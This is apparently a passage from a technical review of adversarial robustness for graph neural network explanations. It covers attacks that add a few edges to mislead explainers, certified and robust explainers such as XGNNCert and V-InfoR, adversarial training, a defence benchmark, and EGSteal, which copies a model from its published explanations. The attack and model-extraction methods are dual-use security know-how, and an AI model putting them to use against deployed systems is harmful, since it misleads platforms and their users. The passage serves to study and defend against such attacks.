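An attack on the explanation can do harm even if the prediction stays correct. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a social network that correctly flags a malicious user. A sensible explanation would point to the user's links with other malicious users. If the user adds links to ordinary people, the explainer may attribute the flag to those links instead, and the platform may flag the ordinary people as well.

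The attacker knows the loss that the explainer minimises and sees the edges it returns, but doesn't know its parameters. The attacker can change only two edges and can't delete any edge in the original explanation. The prediction must stay correct, and the degree distribution must stay almost the same. The loss-based attack chooses the changes that would most affect the explainer's loss. The deduction-based attack approximates how the explainer learns its mask, then chooses the changes that would most reduce the weights on the original explanatory edges.

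The results are given as an "overlap ratio", which actually measures the lack of overlap:

$$\frac{|E_S \setminus E'_S|}{|E_S|}$$

$E_S$ and $E'_S$ are the explanatory edges before and after the attack. A score of 65% means that 65% of the edges in $E_S$ are missing from $E'_S$. GSAT, in the last row, is an explainer that learns which edges to attend to.

| Explainer and data | Random changes | Loss-based | Deduction-based |
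|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, MUTAG | 34.6% | 63.4% | 64.8% |
| GNNExplainer, OGBN-Products | 21.1% | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| PGExplainer, MUTAG | 44.7% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| PGExplainer, Tree-Cycles | 5.3% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| PGExplainer, OGBN-Products | 7.7% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| GSAT, MUTAG | 26.1% | 68.5% | 69.9% |

Both attacks altered the explanations far more than random changes to the graph did, especially PGExplainer's explanations on the larger graphs. On MUTAG, random changes alone replaced a quarter to nearly half of the explanation. The GNNExplainer figures probably partly reflect the explainer's own randomness. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports that different runs of GNNExplainer gave different explanations of the same graph, even with no noise. The comparison doesn't include a baseline with unchanged graphs, which would show how much of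 each score comes from this randomness.

Switching to another explainer offers limited protection. Li, Pang and colleagues altered graphs to mislead three explainers, then ran four explainers of other types on the same graphs. On MUTAG, the deduction-based attack changed 53.5% of the edges that a saliency method returned, compared with 17.7% for random changes.

Keeping the explainer's loss secret weakened the attack more in some cases than in others. When the attacker had to guess the loss, the score for GNNExplainer on MUTAG fell from 64.8% to 42.5%, not far above the 34.6% for random changes. For PGExplainer on Tree-Cycles, it fell only to 34.5%, still more than six times the score for random changes.

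### How much of the damage comes from the explainer

GXAttack, from Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, has the same aim but gives the attacker full access to the model and the explainer. It looks for edge changes that maximise

$$\sum_{c} p(c \mid G)\,\log p(c \mid G') \;+\; \beta\left(1 - \frac{M \cdot M'}{\|M\|\,\|M'\|}\right)$$

where $G$ and $G'$ are the original and altered graphs, and $M$ and $M'$ are PGExplainer's edge scores for them. The first term keeps the class probabilities close to the originals, and the second rewards a change in the explanation.

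The tests of GXAttack used seven synthetic datasets with known explanations and allowed up to 15 edge changes, or 10 on the smallest graph. On average, GXAttack used between three and seven. Explanation accuracy is the number of edges that the returned and correct explanations share, divided by the number that appear in either. On the Syn2 dataset, the attack lowered PGExplainer's accuracy from 0.64 to 0.38. The attack changed at most 0.2% of the predicted labels on any dataset. Fifteen random edge changes across the graph had almost no effect on explanation accuracy, except on the smallest graph, where it fell by 0.04.

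A control explainer that assigns random scores makes these results harder to interpret. The table gives single-run accuracy on Syn2 for this control and several other explainers.

| Explainer | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.648 | 0.347 | 46% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.711 | 0.397 | 44% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.708 | 0.397 | 44% |
| SubgraphX | 0.532 | 0.375 | 30% |
| Random scores | 0.170 | 0.096 | 44% |

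Li, Geisler and colleagues interpret the drop in the other explainers' accuracy as evidence that the attack transfers. But accuracy fell by the same proportion for an explainer that ignores the model, which an attacker can't mislead. A likely reason is that every explainer returned the top quarter of the edges. If the attack connects the target to a larger part of the graph, that quarter contains more edges, and more of them are wrong.

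On the other five datasets in this test, accuracy fell by 21% to 35% with random scores and by 30% to 37% with PGExplainer. Some of the effect is therefore probably real, but it is smaller than the main results suggest. The attack also changed PGExplainer's scores very little. The average cosine similarity between the scores before and after the attack was 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the dataset.

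This is less of a problem for the two-edge attacks, because Li, Pang and colleagues measured which of the original edges dropped out of the explanation. A stricter cut-off may help a defender if the explanation has only become longer and less precise, but it won't help if the explainer now ranks the wrong edges first.

### Explainers built for corrupted graphs

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) argue in *V-InFoR* that a robust explainer should ignore changes to the graph that leave the prediction the same. It should include changes that alter the prediction, because they are the reason for the new one. A defender looking for planted edges would want the same from an explainer.

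The first experiments used BA-3Motifs, a synthetic dataset. In graphs whose predictions did not change, randomly flipping 20% of the edges reduced the quality of six explainers' output by an average of 31%. An attack that changed predictions by altering up to 10% of the edges reduced it by 41%.

The explainer V-InfoR learns a probability distribution of node representations from many graphs and samples from it, instead of directly using one graph's possibly corrupted representations. It then selects edges that preserve the prediction while carrying as little other information as possible. It doesn't require the explanation to be small or connected, because planted edges may be scattered across the graph.

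The score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency corresponds to the fidelity test that keeps only the explanation, and necessity to the test that removes it. With 20% random noise, V-InfoR scored 0.285 on MUTAG, compared with 0.221 for the best of six other explainers. Under the 10% attack, it scored 0.543, compared with 0.490.

These are real gains, but necessity remained low. Under the attack, removing V-InfoR's explanation changed the prediction for only 43% of the MUTAG graphs, so a defender who deleted those edges would usually have left the wrong prediction in place. The score also doesn't measure how many of the planted edges V-InfoR found. The attack targeted the classifier, not the explainer, and V-InfoR has no guarantee against attacks on the explanation.

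*Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* proposes RCExplainer, which bases its explanations on decision boundaries that many graphs share. These explanations changed less under random noise than those of the other methods tested. *Towards Robust Heterogeneous Graph Explanations under Structural Perturbations*, by Lu, Jiao and colleagues, addresses the same problem for graphs with several types of nodes and edges.

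### Voting on the explanation

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, do offer a guarantee. Their method, XGNNCert, classifies and explains many variants of a graph and takes a vote:

1. Assign every pair of nodes, joined or not, to one of $T$ groups using a fixed hash function. The default is 70 groups.
2. Build one variant for each group. It contains the real edges in that group, plus every possible edge from about 30% of the other groups.
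3. Classify all the variants, and take the most common label as the prediction.
4. Run the explainer on the variants that gave this label. An edge gets a vote from each variant in which its score is in the top 30%.
5. Return the $k$ edges of the real graph that have the most votes.

Because the edges from other groups are in a variant whether or not they exist in the real graph, changing one edge affects only the variant for its own group. It can therefore take at most one vote from one candidate and give at most one to another. Ignoring ties, the prediction survives any $M$ changes, and at least $\lambda$ of the $k$ explanatory edges remain, if

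$$2M < n_y - n_b \quad \text{and} \quad 2M < n_l - n_h$$

Here $n_y$ and $n_b$ are the votes for the winning label and the runner-up. The explanatory edge ranked $\lambda$-th gets $n_l$ votes, and the rival edge ranked $(k - \lambda + 1)$-th gets $n_h$. The rivals include edges the attacker could add, so the guarantee covers additions like the edge to d.

Suppose the labels have 50 and 20 votes, and the two edges have 40 and 27. The first condition allows up to 14 changes and the second up to 6, so the certified perturbation size is 6.

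In tests on SG+House, a synthetic dataset with five edges in each correct explanation, at least two of the five were guaranteed to remain after any set of changes up to a limit that averaged 6.2. Two edges give a defender little to work with, but the guarantee covers every attack within that limit, including adaptive attacks, as long as the explanatory edges are left in place.

XGNNCert also did much better than V-InfoR against the researchers' own two-edge attack. The attack replaced 48% to 84% of V-InfoR's explanatory edges across five datasets, but at most 7.4% of XGNNCert's.

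The guarantee is about stability, so an explanation that was wrong to begin with can stay wrong. It also requires the explanatory edges to stay in place, which limits its use for inspecting a graph that someone has already attacked. If the explanation contains edges the attacker added, the clean graph lacks them, so the guarantee does not cover the clean graph's explanation.

The main drawback is that the explainer has to run up to $T$ times. The extra memory grows as $0.3\,T\,|V|^2$, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes. For a graph the size of Cora, that is roughly 150 million additional edges, so the method is better suited to small graphs such as molecules.

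Li, Pang and colleagues say that XGNNCert preserves the explainer's ordinary accuracy. With 70 groups, PGExplainer's accuracy fell only from 0.740 to 0.725 on SG+House, but it fell from 0.552 to 0.468 on one set of real molecules and from 0.531 to 0.373 on another.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise such ensembles in *Robust Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Graph Curvatures* because the members can contradict one another. They also object to retraining the model to make its explanations stable, because the explanations then describe a different model. Their method instead adds two geometric properties of edges, curvature and resistance, to an existing explainer's objective. Curvature reflects how closely the neighbourhoods of an edge's two endpoints are connected. Resistance, defined as if the graph were an electrical circuit, is low when many other paths join the endpoints.

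These properties can provably bound how robust an explanation is. This gives a defender a weaker guarantee than a certified number of edge changes. Across nine datasets, the method improved robustness by up to 10% in relative terms and fidelity in 80% of cases. It doesn't change the model or need dozens of variants, but calculating resistance exactly takes a lot of computation on large graphs.

### Explaining a hardened model again

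After hardening a model, the defender has to explain it again to look for remaining weaknesses. In *Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial Training*, Loveland, Hiszpanski and colleagues (2021) tested whether hardening makes the explanations more reliable. They trained GCNs to distinguish 402 explosive molecules from 2,524 pharmaceutical ones. The adversarial training altered either the node features or the network's internal representations, but did not directly add or delete edges.

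The correct explanations weren't known, so the study compared each explanation with one from an untrained network with random weights. A strong correlation suggests that the explainer is responding to the data or the architecture rather than to anything the model has learned. For plain gradients, adversarial training on the node features lowered the average correlation from 0.50 to 0.41, while altering the internal representations gave 0.51. For Grad-CAM, the average correlation was 0.47 in every case.

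They also asked a chemist to choose between unlabelled explanations of 50 molecules. The chemist preferred gradients from the adversarially trained model about 85% of the time, and these tended to highlight complete nitro groups. This is encouraging, but it is one expert's opinion, and explanations that match a chemist's intuition don't necessarily reflect how the model makes its predictions.

The benefit didn't extend to edges. On a network of 3,783 Bitcoin accounts, GNNExplainer was about equally precise with or without adversarial training. Loveland and colleagues suggest that the training helps only if it attacks the part of the input that the explainer describes. If so, a defender who relies on edge explanations would need to train on altered edges.

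### A benchmark of defences and explanations

*Robustness questions the interpretability of graph neural networks* (Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues, 2025) compares seven defences on six GNNs and five datasets, using GNNExplainer to generate the explanations. A companion toolkit, GNN-AID, lets researchers run attacks, defences and explainers together. The table gives some of the results on two measures. The first is the distance between explanations before and after small random changes to the graph, so lower is better. The second is how faithfully the explanation reproduces the model's behaviour, with 1 as the best score.

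| Graphs and layers | Change under noise: no defence | Adversarial training | Jaccard filter | Fidelity: no defence | Adversarial training | Jaccard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, 2 layers | 1.50 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.846 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Citation, 3 layers | 1.61 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.760 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Amazon, 2 layers | 2.23 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.796 | 0.890 | 0.885 |
| Amazon, 3 layers | 2.44 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.925 | 0.843 | 0.850 |

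Lukyanov and colleagues conclude that defences generally improve explanations, though by different amounts. In their results, however, all seven defences lowered fidelity in the three-layer models on Amazon's product graphs. Explanations were far more stable with adversarial training than with no defence, although the paper warns that adversarial training harms stability. Compared with the other defences, it produced less stable explanations than most on the citation graphs but was among the more stable on the Amazon graphs.

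Of the architectures tested, GIN had the explanations that changed the most under noise, averaged over the defences. On the Amazon graphs, the average change was 1.47 for GIN and 0.48 for a two-layer GraphSAGE.

Part of the improvement may come from how the explanations are measured. In the two-layer citation models, explanations covered 35% of the input without a defence and 1% with adversarial training. When nearly all the scores are zero, two explanations can't be far apart, so the measured change falls even if they highlight different things.

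In the three-layer citation models, all seven defences had a fidelity score of exactly 0.995, which is suspicious because some filter edges and others change the training. The gap between defended and undefended models may therefore come from something else the defended models had in common, such as a training setting, rather than from the defences.

GNNExplainer appeared very consistent in this benchmark, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between repeated runs. The reports that it is unstable could still be right, because the GXAttack results show that two sets of scores can be almost identical by this measure while their top-ranked edges differ. A defender who acts only on the top few edges should therefore compare those edges directly. The benchmark also used random noise, so it doesn't show whether a hardened model's explanations would withstand GXAttack or the two-edge attacks.

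### Explanations that help outsiders copy a model

Publishing explanations can also help outsiders copy a model. In *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) study an outsider who can send a limited number of graphs to an online model and receives a label and an importance score for each node. Their method, EGSteal, trains the copy on these responses.

EGSteal uses the scores to train the copy to rank nodes in the same order as the original, so the copy learns which parts of a graph matter as well as which label to give. It also gets several training examples from each query by removing unimportant nodes or changing their edges and assuming that the label stays the same. This helps when queries are paid or rationed. Changes to seemingly unimportant edges sometimes flip a prediction, so some of these labels may be wrong, but on molecular datasets EGSteal had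 advantages over methods that don't use explanations.

A grey-box attacker could also use a good copy as the surrogate needed to plan attacks. Li, Pang and colleagues' attacks on explainers likewise start from the edges that the explainer returns. Defenders who use explanations to find weaknesses can keep those explanations private, which makes both kinds of attack harder.

### Checks before acting on an explanation

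A defender should first run the explainer several times on the same graph and count how many of the top-ranked edges recur. If 20% of them change between runs, a 25% change after an attack is little evidence that the attack affected the explanation. Another check that takes little compute is Loveland and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network. If the explainer ranks edges similarly for both networks, its ranking is of little use for finding the trained model's weaknesses.

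The next step is to attack the explainer with a few changes to the graph, as Li, Pang and colleagues did, and check whether the edges that the defender plans to act on still rank near the top of the explanation. Agreement between two explainers is weaker evidence than it seems, because changes designed to mislead one often mislead others.

Before deleting an edge or adding it to the training data, the defender can compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing random edges from the same neighbourhood. After retraining, they should attack the model again as well as explain it, because an edge that no longer appears in the explanation may still be a weakness, particularly if the new explanations are much shorter.

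Deleting a legitimate edge can also correct a prediction, so a successful repair does not prove that the deleted edge was malicious. Checking that requires evidence from outside the model, such as when the edge appeared and which account created it.
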